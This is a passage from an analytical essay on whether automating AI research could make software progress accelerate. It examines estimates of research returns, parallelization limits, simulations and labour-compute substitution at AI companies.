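The prior still influences the estimates. Every median in the table lies between the naive ratio and 1, the middle of the prior. Erdil and colleagues also had to set a typical speed of progress in the prior, and they chose the one that would let technology and research input grow together at steady rates. They warn that this choice matters a great deal, because with one observation the method tends to attribute slower progress partly to diminishing returns. The choice also introduces an assumption close to the one behind the naive ratio, which may help explain why the two methods give such similar results for computer vision and reinforcement learning.

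A simplified example shows how much a prior can change an estimate. Suppose one measurement gives an r of 1.5, and the modeller considers it as reliable as the prior. If the two combine on a logarithmic scale, a prior centred on 0.5 gives an r of 0.87, and a prior centred on 1 gives 1.22. Two modellers with these priors and the same measurement would therefore disagree about whether progress accelerates. With four independent measurements of 1.5, their estimates would be 1.20 and 1.38, both above the threshold for acceleration.

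The intervals also assume that the equation is right, which can't be tested with one observation. In chess, with 255 observations, the naive ratio was almost three times too high. An error of that size would lower the computer vision ratio to about 0.5. There is no reason to expect the same error there, but a single average growth rate would not reveal it.

### An error in research input

An error in research input can move r across the threshold, as in the earlier example of staff and computing power. In the following illustration, efficiency grows by 70% a year in log terms, so it roughly doubles each year.

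| Yearly growth of research input, in log terms | r |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 |
| 60% | 1.17 |
| 70% | 1.0 |
| 80% | 0.88 |
| 90% | 0.78 |

A forecaster who knows efficiency growth exactly, but input growth only to within 20 percentage points, can't tell whether the field's r is above or below 1. The naive ratio for computer vision implies that the number of authors grew by about 64% a year, but those authors also used rapidly growing amounts of computing power. If research input including that computing power grew by more than 92% a year, r would be below 1. The Bayesian interval leaves out this possibility because the calculation treats the author count as correct.

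### Limits on parallel research

All these fits assume that λ stays the same however much research input grows. With the Stockfish value of λ, ten times as much research input makes progress 2.5 times as fast, and a million times as much makes it about 225 times as fast. The equation sets no upper limit on this speed-up. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this extrapolation is implausible.

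Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, begins his argument with a difference between production and research. Two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work discovers nothing extra. More researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. Trammell imagines engineers trying to double the productivity of a robot factory within ten minutes. They would have to identify, implement and test improvements, probably several times over, and no number of extra engineers would make ten minutes enough. In a conversation published by Epoch AI, Anson Ho similarly says that OpenAI could not speed up algorithmic progress without limit by running a trillion copies of GPT-3, its 2020 language model.

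Trammell therefore adds a second quantity to the model, which he calls parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods for dividing, coordinating and recombining research. Effective research input is the smaller of the raw research input and the amount that current parallelization technology can use. A system that lets several AI agents share one project raises that limit, as does a simulator that lets engineers test many factory designs at once.

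Past growth rates can mislead because the ceiling may not have limited them. Trammell thinks parallelization technology usually improved fast enough for researchers to remain the scarcer input. If so, historical data show how progress responds to more researchers, but not how high the ceiling is or how fast it can rise. Automation could add researchers so quickly that the ceiling becomes the constraint for the first time.

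If r is below 1, self-improvement on fixed inputs doesn't explode in Trammell's model either. If r is above 1, the outcome depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. If it keeps up with research input, self-improvement explodes as usual. If it falls behind but still improves faster than exponential growth requires, progress accelerates more slowly. If it improves only fast enough for exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without causing indefinite acceleration.

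Trammell doesn't estimate the delay, and notes that hardly anyone has studied how quickly the ceiling can rise. A simple calculation can still show the range of possibilities. Suppose that λ = 1 and β = 0.67, so that r is 1.5, that the ceiling already limits research, and that the first doubling of software efficiency takes a year.

| Rise in the ceiling for each 1% gain in software efficiency | Each doubling compared with the last | Result |
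|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21% shorter | The equation reaches infinity after about 5 years |
| 0.8% | 9% shorter | The equation reaches infinity after about 11 years |
| 0.67% | Same length | Exponential growth |
| 0.5% | 12% longer | Growth slows |

In this illustration, acceleration requires the ceiling to rise by more than 1/r percent for each 1% gain in efficiency. A modest shortfall more than doubles the time to the explosion, and a slightly larger shortfall prevents it. A ceiling far above current research input would have no effect until the number of AI researchers reached it.

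Trammell gives two reasons to expect a ceiling in AI research. Experiments have serial depth, because many steps in a training run must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once, but shortening each run takes faster chips or other technical advances. Researchers also have to coordinate. A million of them are useful only if they can avoid repeating each other's work and learn from each other's results.

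The ceiling may be gradual rather than a fixed point beyond which extra researchers are useless. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) credits Trammell with a version in which a growing population of AI researchers first takes on the work that is easiest to divide. The remaining work is harder to divide, so λ falls as the population grows. A λ estimated from a small population would then be too high for a large one.

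Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, reaches a related conclusion from the time one round of self-improvement takes, which he calls the generation time. He shows that technology can't reach infinity in finite time unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. If each round takes at least a month, any finite period contains a finite number of rounds, however large each improvement is. Growth could still be faster than exponential, and Ord gives examples of equations whose growth rate keeps rising forever without technology reaching infinity in finite time. The power-law equation in the standard model can't represent such cases, because any exponent that produces faster-than-exponential growth also produces infinity in finite time.

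Trammell argues convincingly that a ceiling exists, but his argument doesn't show that it matters at the scale forecasters care about. Economists already assume that explosive growth holds only over a limited range, so a ceiling above that range would change little. Trammell thinks that replacing human researchers with machines could bring a large one-time gain in coordination. He also lists benefits that don't depend on adding researchers, such as more capable AI researchers and, eventually, AI teams that think in more varied ways than human ones. The standard model may therefore overstate the gain from adding researchers while leaving out gains from quality.

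### Testing for a ceiling

An experiment with different-sized groups of AI agents, like the one described earlier for estimating λ, could also locate the ceiling on parallel work. Trammell proposes finding the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work or slow each other down, then testing how far better coordination tools raise that size. Each group should start from the same code, so that rising difficulty isn't mistaken for a limit on parallel work.

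His suggested problem is the training efficiency of NanoGPT, a small language model. In an existing public contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants try to train the model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI agents, used the contest to estimate the returns to human work and found that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in labour. Experiments with agents can use this figure as a human benchmark.

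AI agents can already work on this kind of problem. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (Prime Intellect, 2026) reports that two coding agents carried out about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. On a version of the contest that allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings, the agents cut the number of training steps from a human baseline of 2,990 to 2,930, or 2%. Prime Intellect didn't compare different numbers of agents, so its result can't locate a ceiling on the gains from adding more. A proper test would give groups of different sizes the same computing budget, then repeat the comparison with a budget that grows with the group. Otherwise, a shortage of chips could be mistaken for poor coordination.

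The contest's history could provide further evidence without new training runs. If its improvements work independently of each other, different people could have found them at the same time, but if later improvements work only because of earlier ones, extra researchers could probably have done little to shorten the sequence. However, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* notes that entrants can exploit quirks of the benchmark and that the speedrun, which uses a small model, misses effects that depend on scale.

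### Chess as a stand-in for frontier AI

Stockfish's efficiency figure measures the computing time needed to run the program at a given strength, whereas most AI series measure the resources needed for training. The chess data therefore match the theory's definition of efficiency unusually well.

The match is worse for research input, because Fishtest records experiments but not the time programmers spend thinking of changes to test. If the number of programmers grew more slowly than the number of tests, total research input also grew more slowly than the series shows, and r would probably be higher. More importantly, the data can't show what would happen if AI supplied unlimited programmers while testing capacity stayed fixed. An AI laboratory would face that situation if it automated its researchers but couldn't buy more chips.

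Chess research is also easier to divide than much of AI research. Volunteers' computers can play thousands of separate games at once, and each game has a clear result. A laboratory may have to train a large model for weeks before it knows whether a change works, and later experiments may depend on the outcome. λ should therefore be higher in chess, so Stockfish's value of 0.39 is a reason to doubt that AI research scales one for one with the number of researchers. This is limited evidence, because Fishtest's λ describes the effect of additional tests and is a poor guide to the effect of additional thinking.

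The largest difference between chess engines and AI research may be scale. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, reports research suggesting that the algorithmic improvements with the greatest effect on large models also take the most computing power to find and confirm. If this is right, useful AI experiments need more computing power as models grow, and chess results won't capture that increase. Tests on small models could miss the most important improvements or favour changes that stop helping at larger scale.

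The Stockfish estimate is good evidence that returns to software research can be close to 1, the value that some multi-sector models use for software. It is much weaker evidence for preferring 0.8 over 1.2 for frontier AI. Estimating returns directly from language models avoids extrapolating from chess engines, but there are far fewer observations than the 255 available for chess.

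## Language models and a simulation built on judgement

Language models have no counterpart to the rating records that Stockfish's developers keep. AI companies change the algorithms, training data and computing power together from one model to the next, and they rarely train an old design at the new size to see what each change contributed. Modellers therefore have to infer algorithmic progress from the improvement that computing power does not explain. Algorithmic progress here means the yearly fall in the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability.

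### Algorithmic progress as a residual

The method comes from growth accounting. Economists calculate total factor productivity by subtracting the contributions of labour and capital from the growth of output, and they call the remainder the Solow residual. For AI, modellers subtract the contribution of training computing power. They estimate it with a scaling law, a formula for how capability rises with computing power when methods stay the same. Let T be the computing power that went into training a model, and C the computing power that the old methods would have needed to match it. Then

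A = C / T

Suppose a company trains this year's model with 4 times the computing power of last year's, and the new model performs as well as the scaling law predicts for 12 times last year's. The remaining factor of 3 is attributed to better algorithms.

Any error in C or T carries over into A. If outsiders overestimate the new model's computing power by a factor of two, true progress was sixfold, and r would be 1.6 for a company whose staff triples each year. If they underestimate it by the same factor, true progress was only 1.5-fold, and r would be 0.37 for the same company. The same error matters less over a longer period, but even over four years it leaves r between 0.84 and 1.16, so r could still be on either side of the threshold.

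The residual also includes improvements that few people would call algorithmic. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that most of what is counted as algorithmic progress comes from better data, such as better-filtered web text and expensive custom material for the later stages of training. If so, spending on data should count as research input, and a modeller who leaves it out will overestimate r. The kind of data also matters for future progress. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering gives a one-time gain, whereas AI systems might help produce the custom material.

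Selection can also distort the residual. Researchers can compare only the models that developers chose to finish and release, which leaves out disappointing training runs. If each year's released models were twice as efficient as the typical attempt, the factor of two would cancel out of the growth rate. But the bias may grow as the field does more training runs. Suppose that luck makes the efficiency of runs vary with a standard deviation of a factor of two, and that the estimate follows the best model of each year. The best of 100 runs will then typically be about twice as efficient as the best of 10. If a field expands from 10 runs a year to 100 over four years, this effect inflates its measured progress by a factor of about 1.18 a year. Dividing a measured rate of 3x a year by this factor leaves about 2.5x. If staff triple each year, r then falls from 1.0 to 0.85.

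Developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, but a small model's total doesn't include the computing power used for the larger model. This can make the methods behind recent small models look more efficient than they are.

### What the published rates imply

Cunningham and colleagues collect the main estimates of algorithmic progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates 3x a year for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. This means that the computing power needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. Also for pretraining, *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) finds 1.5x for small models and 2.5x for frontier models. For the whole training process, including the later stages, *Forecasting AI time horizon under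 compute slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates 3.5x, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Anson Ho, 2026) estimates 10x.

The simplest measure of research input is staff. In Epoch AI's data, total staff at frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. The company-level figures in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) give a similar rate for OpenAI and Anthropic from 2022 to 2024. Dividing the logarithm of yearly progress by the logarithm of yearly staff growth gives r.

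| Estimate | Coverage | Yearly progress | r if staff doubles each year | r if staff triples each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | Pretraining | 1.5x | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier models | Pretraining | 2.5x | 1.3 | 0.83 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining | 3x | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Whole process | 3.5x | 1.8 | 1.1 |
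| Anson Ho | Whole process | 10x | 3.3 | 2.1 |

The lowest and highest values of r differ ninefold, mostly because the estimates of progress differ. Using a tripling of staff instead of a doubling lowers r by only about a third. The two estimates of yearly progress for the whole process differ almost threefold, so differences in what the estimates cover can't explain all of the disagreement.

Some of the divisions also combine mismatched numbers. The 3x estimate dates from 2024 and describes earlier models, but the staff figures run to 2025. Many of the staff work on later stages of training or on products, so dividing pretraining progress by total staff counts their work but not what it produced. A rate for the whole training process fits the staff count better, but it depends more on recent models, and outsiders know least about how much computing power those used.

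### Adding computing power to research input

Staff is only part of what a company puts into research. Ho and Whitfill, whose proposal for randomised computing budgets is described above, tried two broader measures.

Their first measure counts published papers on language processing and deep learning, on the reasoning that more productive researchers publish more. They then applied the Bayesian method of Erdil and colleagues, because they had only one average rate of progress. Their central estimate of r exceeded 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and was highest for language models. But a count of papers on language leaves out ideas from other fields. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses "residual connections", which owe much to work on computer vision. Adding all papers on vision would include much unrelated research.

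The second measure uses OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. If software improves at a constant rate, r is the growth of efficiency divided by a weighted average of the growth of the two inputs:

r = g_A / (ε · g_K + (1 − ε) · g_L)

Here g_K is the growth of computing power, g_L the growth of staff, and ε the percentage by which research input rises when computing power rises by 1%. Ho and Whitfill can't observe ε, so they estimate it from computing power's share of research spending. The two should be equal if companies divide their budgets efficiently. OpenAI's 2024 budget had about $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research computing, which puts computing power's share at 59%. Counting only research staff, but including their stock compensation and a wider set of research costs, raises this share to about 75%. Ho and Whitfill settle on 67%.

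In logarithmic terms, they put the growth of computing power at 1.3 a year, staff at 0.85 and efficiency at 1.1, which correspond to factors of 3.7, 2.3 and 3. Research input therefore grows at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15, and

r = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

If staff were the only input, the same figures would give an r of 1.3. Adding computing power moves r across the threshold because OpenAI's computing power grew much faster than its staff.

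The spending share hardly affects r, which is 0.99 at a share of 59% and 0.93 at 75%. The rate of algorithmic progress matters far more, since a rate of 3.5x a year would raise r to 1.1 and a rate of 10x would raise it to 2.0.

Ho and Whitfill suggest that estimates based on company data may be too low, because companies use ideas from universities, where staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly. Including academic research would lower the growth of research input and raise r, though no one has good data on academic computing power over time. The rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may also have sped up algorithmic progress. In that case the rate of progress was not constant, and the formula doesn't strictly apply.

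A larger correction lowers r. If the number of chips is fixed, r must be multiplied by the elasticity of research input with respect to labour, here 0.33. Ho and Whitfill say that this puts all their estimates below 1, the level needed for the feedback loop to sustain itself. For the OpenAI figures, r falls to about 0.32. It would be only 0.66 even if algorithms improved 10-fold a year, and reaching 1 would take an improvement of more than 30-fold a year.

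That correction assumes the spending share stays the same however much labour AI supplies. It also treats smarter AI as more copies of the same AI. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinite copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, would probably have little effect on the world, while a smarter system might add far more to research than its computing cost suggests. But if the output of research is intelligence rather than efficiency, it has plausibly grown more slowly, which would lower r. Ho and Whitfill know of little evidence on how to convert intelligence into research input.

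For these reasons they expect little more from fitting existing data and argue for experiments. One would hold the algorithm fixed and change the training data to find out how much of the residual comes from data. Another would check whether methods that work in small training runs still help in large ones. Experiments at the frontier cost as much as a frontier training run, so only a few organisations could do them. One commenter on their post doubted the approach and suggested studying the obstacles to automating real research tasks, such as AI systems' difficulty in learning on the job. Studying those obstacles can help to estimate when research will be automated, but it doesn't show whether progress would accelerate afterwards.

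### Progress that depends on scale

The formula A = C / T assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computing power at every model size. Gundlach and colleagues' two rates contradict this, and Cunningham and colleagues consider the evidence conclusive. If recent methods help large models more than small ones, part of the progress attributed to algorithms would not have happened without growth in computing power.

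To show how far this could go, Cunningham and colleagues give a deliberately extreme model in an appendix:

C = min(A, T) · T

In this model, a better algorithm (a higher A) raises capability only while A is below T, the company's computing power. Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it to 1,000 or even a million adds nothing, because capability can't exceed T². If the company then doubles its computing power to 200, capability rises to 40,000 because its existing algorithms can use the extra computing power.

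The ordinary residual would badly mislead a modeller in such a world. If the algorithms are already ahead of the hardware and computing power grows fourfold a year, capability grows 16-fold a year. Dividing by the growth in computing power then gives algorithmic progress of 4x a year. With staff doubling each year, r is 2, well above the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. But capability would stop improving as soon as the company stopped adding chips.

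Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more hopeful explanation for the same evidence. Algorithms may favour large scale because companies were scaling up and looked for methods that would suit their next, larger model. A company with no prospect of more chips would have little reason to look for methods that need them, and no way to test such methods. It might instead find better ways to use small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change. An AI system set to improve itself on fixed hardware could redirect its research in the same way.

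One figure in their paper gives this explanation some support. The training time needed to match GPT-2, which is small by current standards, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026 through algorithmic progress, or about 2.5x a year. That is well above the 1.5x that Gundlach and colleagues find at small scale. The two numbers don't measure quite the same thing, and matching GPT-2 has become a popular optimisation challenge. But if small models improve quickly once people work on them deliberately, we would expect a gap in this direction. Josephson finds that the most valuable improvements take the most computing power to find and confirm, which is evidence for the less hopeful explanation.

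Davidson made a similar correction in an online comment. He wrote that researchers may have found the easy improvements at each new scale of hardware, and that with fixed hardware there would be no new scale. He compared two estimates for image recognition. OpenAI, which measured progress towards a fixed level of performance, found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, whereas Epoch AI found that it doubled every 9 months. If OpenAI's slower rate applied to the period in Erdil and colleagues' study, their simple ratio for computer vision would fall from 1.45 to about 0.82.

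The extreme model is too pessimistic about the present, since Gundlach and colleagues still find some progress at small scale. But for a forecast with fixed chips, their small-scale rate is at least as relevant as any frontier rate. A forecaster who uses a frontier rate should state that this assumes researchers can redirect their efforts.

### Whether software progress outpaces research

In a report published by the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson apply r to a future in which AI systems do the whole job of developing AI, from choosing questions to training the next model, while the stock of chips stays fixed. They first argue that soon after such systems exist, a company could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, so progress would suddenly become much faster.

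They then ask whether it would keep accelerating. In the fields they take r from, software has probably improved faster than the number of human researchers has grown, so they conclude that r probably exceeds 1. In that case, far more advanced systems could follow within months.

The comparison is simple and uses the right threshold, but its result depends on counting only people. In Ho and Whitfill's OpenAI figures, software also improves faster than staff grows, at 1.1 a year against 0.85, but slightly more slowly than staff and computing power combined. Eth and Davidson's conclusion is therefore less safe for frontier AI, where researchers' computing power has grown faster than their number, than for fields where it has not.

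Recent evidence also bears on how much a large number of automated researchers would be worth. Cunningham and colleagues report that METR compared spending on AI agents with spending on human labour in the NanoGPT contest. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their returns fell much faster than those of human labour, and their performance roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. The agents' curve comes from a single run in 2026, and Eth and Davidson are writing about much more capable systems. Still, the comparison shows that an AI researcher that matches people on a short task may not match them when both have a large budget.

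Eth and Davidson discuss two obstacles at length. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of AI could take months. They answer both by arguing that better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips could do more of them in less time.

The reply works, but developers can't use the same part of an efficiency gain both to shorten training and to improve the model. If efficiency improves tenfold, a company that used to train for three months can train for three months again with ten times the effective computing power, or train an equivalent of the old model in nine days. It can also split the gain and train a model with about three times the effective computing power in a month. If developers shorten their training runs, progress therefore accelerates less than an r estimated from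 the full gain would suggest.

### Simulating from judged ranges

Eth and Davidson's analysis indicates the direction of the effect but not its size. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, August 2025) estimates how fast progress would become and how far it would go before it faded. They give a probability of about 60% that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one.

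Such a calculation depends on the initial speed-up from automation, the returns to research, and how far software is from its limit, the point where it can't be improved further on given chips. No one has data on the initial speed-up or the distance to the limit, so the modeller chooses a range of plausible values for each by judgement. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws one value from each range, runs the growth equation, records the outcome and repeats this thousands of times. The reported probability of an outcome is the share of runs that produce it.

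A small version shows how the inputs produce the answer. Suppose algorithms improved 3x a year before automation and λ is 0.5. The next table gives the initial speed-up needed to fit a given amount of progress into one year. These values are illustrative and not taken from Davidson and Houlden.

| Progress to fit into one year | Rise in software efficiency | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
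| Three years of algorithmic progress | 27-fold | 4.4 | 3 | 2.3 |
| Three years of algorithmic progress and growth in training computing power | 2,500-fold | 18 | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Ten years of algorithmic progress | 59,000-fold | 40 | 10 | 4.6 |

The middle row is there because algorithms account for only part of recent progress. Training computing power has grown 4 to 5x a year since 2010, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If the chips stay fixed, software has to make up for the missing growth in computing power as well as keep improving at its own usual rate. "Three years of AI progress" is therefore a much harder target than three years of algorithmic progress, and a reader needs to know which one a forecast refers to.

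Suppose that each value of r in the table is equally likely, and so are initial speed-ups of 2, 4, 8 and 16. Of the 12 combinations, eight (67%) fit at least three years of algorithmic progress into one year, five reach the middle row's target, and three fit at least ten years into one.

The first result depends mostly on the initial speed-up. Halving every speed-up, to 1, 2, 4 and 8, lowers the probability of three years in one from 67% to 42%. Changing r has less effect, giving a probability of 50% with r fixed at 0.7 and 75% with r fixed at 1.5. Over ten years of progress r matters much more, because the acceleration or slowdown has longer to build up. The probability is then zero with the lower r and 50% with the higher one. A forecast of a short burst therefore depends mainly on a guess about the speed-up at the moment of automation, while a forecast of a long one also needs a good estimate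 of r.

The distance to the limits of software has a different effect, because it rules out some results. If software could improve only another thousandfold on the same chips, no combination would reach the second or third target, but the probability of reaching the first would stay at 67%.

Independent draws can also produce implausible combinations. The initial speed-up equals the jump in research input raised to the power λ, so it can't vary freely once λ is known. A speed-up of 8 takes a 64-fold jump in research input if λ is 0.5, and about a thousandfold jump if λ is 0.3. A simulation that draws the speed-up and λ separately will include runs that combine a low λ with a large speed-up, and few laboratories would have the computing power to achieve this.

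### What judgement adds

Critics of the 60% figure have focused on the sources of its inputs, such as the estimates from five laboratory employees. No experiment has measured the quantity those employees estimated, so some judgement is unavoidable. Davidson and Houlden also provide an online tool for their model, so readers can replace a range they distrust. That answers the charge of false precision better than defending any one guess would.

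Judgement also affects the parameter that does have data behind it, though less obviously. In the comment on hardware scale, Davidson started from measured returns and adjusted his estimate up or down for each way automated research might differ from the historical record. After one of the downward adjustments, his median for r was still about 3, and he had not yet corrected for fixed hardware. He had a reason for each adjustment but guessed its size, and several moderate guesses multiplied together can change an estimate by more than its statistical margin of error.

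The two Forethought reports shouldn't count as independent evidence either. Davidson and Houlden say both draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues. If those estimates are too high, both reports overestimate acceleration, and running more simulations won't reveal the error.

### A simulation with ranges from data

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) presents a newer simulation that relies more on measurement. The standard model treats research input as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is the amount of research it does on those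 tasks per unit of computing power.

Neither is enough alone. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but the tasks that still need people hold up the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks and there is no more AI labour to go round. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires two separate returns to exceed 1:

efficiency returns = λη / β

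capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

When technology improves by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do falls by μ%. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1. The closer σ is to 1, the less the remaining human tasks hold back research, and the easier the capability condition is to meet.

Tadepalli takes efficiency progress from published estimates and capability progress from the length of tasks AI systems can complete. His central estimates are 3.45 for capability returns (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency returns (0.45 to 2.52). Both conditions hold in 49% of the simulated draws, and efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of them.

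The 49% adds little to those inputs. When the central estimate of the weaker condition lies almost exactly at the threshold, any wide, roughly symmetrical range puts about half the draws on each side. If the draws for efficiency returns follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about 56% of them exceed 1. If efficiency had improved a fifth faster in log terms, about 72% would exceed 1.

Tadepalli's analysis of which input matters is more useful. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, and learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. The remainder depends on how the inputs combine. Progress accelerates in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth. Published estimates of this rate differ by an order of magnitude, more than for any other input.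 A better measurement of algorithmic progress would therefore help answer the question more than a more elaborate model would.

The most important inputs differ between this simulation and the small version above because the two estimate different outcomes. The size of the first jump strongly affects how much progress fits into the first year, but not whether progress eventually accelerates on fixed chips.

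### A ceiling from computing power

Tadepalli considers only the chips that run automated researchers, leaving out those needed for experiments and for training new models. He says that his conditions don't show whether a shortage of chips for either purpose could prevent an explosion. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Forethought describes as a rough research note, treats such a shortage as one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion.

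Economists express the objection with the CES formula. The note reports that, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.83, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of only about 30 compared with today. With equal weights on labour and computing power, the formula gives a ceiling of 32.

Such a ceiling rules out growth to infinity on fixed chips but still allows a very large acceleration. At 30 times the current speed, ten years of algorithmic progress would take four months. With the earlier example's elasticity of 0.5 and ceiling of 2, the same progress would take at least five years. The choice between these two values matters as much as any other choice in the simulations.

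The note supports the objection by quoting writers at Epoch AI, who knew of no good estimate of this elasticity for AI research. Whitfill and Wu have since tried to measure it. Their data imply that AI labour can replace computing power for experiments in one version of the model, but not in the version that allows for the growing size of frontier experiments.

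## Labour and computing power at four AI companies

The progress that additional AI researchers can make with a fixed stock of chips depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power. Economists call two inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Labour can replace some computing power, because researchers with more time can design better experiments and try ideas on small models first, but they still need chips to run the experiments. Whitfill and Wu were the first to estimate σ for leading AI companies.

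The table below applies the CES formula to a company where labour initially has a weight of one third in research input, as in Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI. Computing power for experiments stays fixed, and research input starts at 1.

| σ | Research input with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
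| 0.89 | 2.0 | 5.6 | 28 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 9.8 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 3.2 | 170 | No limit |

Whitfill and Wu obtained values close to 0, 0.89 and 2.58 from the same four companies.

In Whitfill and Wu's model, the condition for explosive growth on fixed chips also depends on σ. If σ is above 1, the usual threshold of r = 1 applies. If σ is exactly 1, the correction for labour's weight raises the threshold to 3 in this example. If σ is below 1, explosive growth requires discoveries to get easier over time (a negative β). A fixed human staff could then produce an explosion without any AI, which they consider fairly implausible.

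### The data

The panel covers DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023 to 2024. That makes 25 company-years, although Whitfill and Wu report 27 observations in the main regressions. They needed five data series for each company and had to fill gaps in all of them.

| Series | Main source | How they filled the gaps |
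|---|---|---|
| Staff (L) | Headcounts from PitchBook, a business database | Assumed that researchers make up a constant share of staff |
| Pay (w) | Staff costs in the accounts of DeepMind (2014–2023) and OpenAI (2016–2018), divided by headcount | Used job postings, salary websites and news reports, and assumed that salary is 40% of total pay |
| Price of computing power (p) | Epoch AI's data on chip rental prices | Guessed which mix of chips each company used each year |
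| Training computing power (T) | Epoch AI's list of notable models, added up by company and year | Repeated the previous year's figure if a company released no major model |
| Research computing power (E) | A press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024 | Set E to a third of T for every company in every year |

### From prices to an elasticity

A company that wants to do a given amount of research as cheaply as possible will shift money between staff and chips until the last dollar buys equally much research from either. In the CES formula, with weight a on labour, this happens when

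((1−a)/a) · (E/L)^(−1/σ) = p/w

Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

ln(E/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + σ · ln((1−a)/a)

The last term is a constant, so σ is the slope of a straight line. If pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computing power and companies respond by using 2% more computing power per employee, σ is 2.

Whitfill and Wu estimate this slope with a separate constant for each company, so permanent differences between companies don't affect it. They assume that AI did none of the research before 2025, though they regard 2024 as borderline. Their baseline estimate of σ is 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which implies that labour and computing power are strong substitutes.

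### Why one change of definition reverses the answer

The baseline treats a given amount of computing power as equally useful for research in 2014 and in 2024. But if researchers must test ideas on models close to the size of the best current ones, each experiment needs more computing power as those models grow. Whitfill and Wu's second version therefore replaces computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments it can pay for:

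N = x · E/T

The factor x allows for learning from smaller runs. If experiments at a thousandth of full size are just as informative, x is 1,000. One experiment costs p · T/x, and substituting N and this price into the earlier equation gives

ln(E/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + (1−σ) · ln T + constant

The estimate of σ drops to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. In theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

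For example, suppose that over some period pay stays constant, the price of computing power falls to a tenth, staff grows tenfold, and computing power for both research and training grows a thousandfold.

| | Input is computing power | Input is frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one unit relative to pay | Falls to a tenth | Rises 100-fold |
| Units per employee | Rise 100-fold | Fall to a tenth |
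| Spending on the input relative to the wage bill | Rises tenfold | Rises tenfold |
| Implied σ | 2 | 0.5 |

The company's accounts are identical in both columns. In the first column, chips became cheaper and the company spent a larger share of its budget on them, as we would expect if chips can replace staff. In the second, experiments became more expensive and the company still spent a larger share on them, as we would expect if staff can do little without them.

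The two versions also differ on whether better algorithms can relieve a shortage of chips. Eth and Davidson answer the bottleneck objection by arguing that more efficient software reduces the compute experiments need. In the second version this doesn't help, because the same software also increases the effective size of the frontier model that the experiments have to match. A company could avoid this problem, at least for a time, by holding its frontier model at a fixed level of capability while the compute needed for experiments fell. It could also avoid it if AI systems were better than human researchers at drawing conclusions from small runs, which would raise x.

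### Choosing between the versions

Whitfill and Wu see advantages in each version. The baseline uses relatively better data. But if the baseline were correct, adding training computing power to the regression shouldn't change the coefficient on prices, and the coefficient changes drastically.

That second argument is weaker than it looks because research computing power is always a third of training computing power in these data. Adding T to the regression therefore puts the same series on both sides of the equation. This can shift the price coefficient even if the baseline is right, and it helps explain why the second version fits 98% of the variation.

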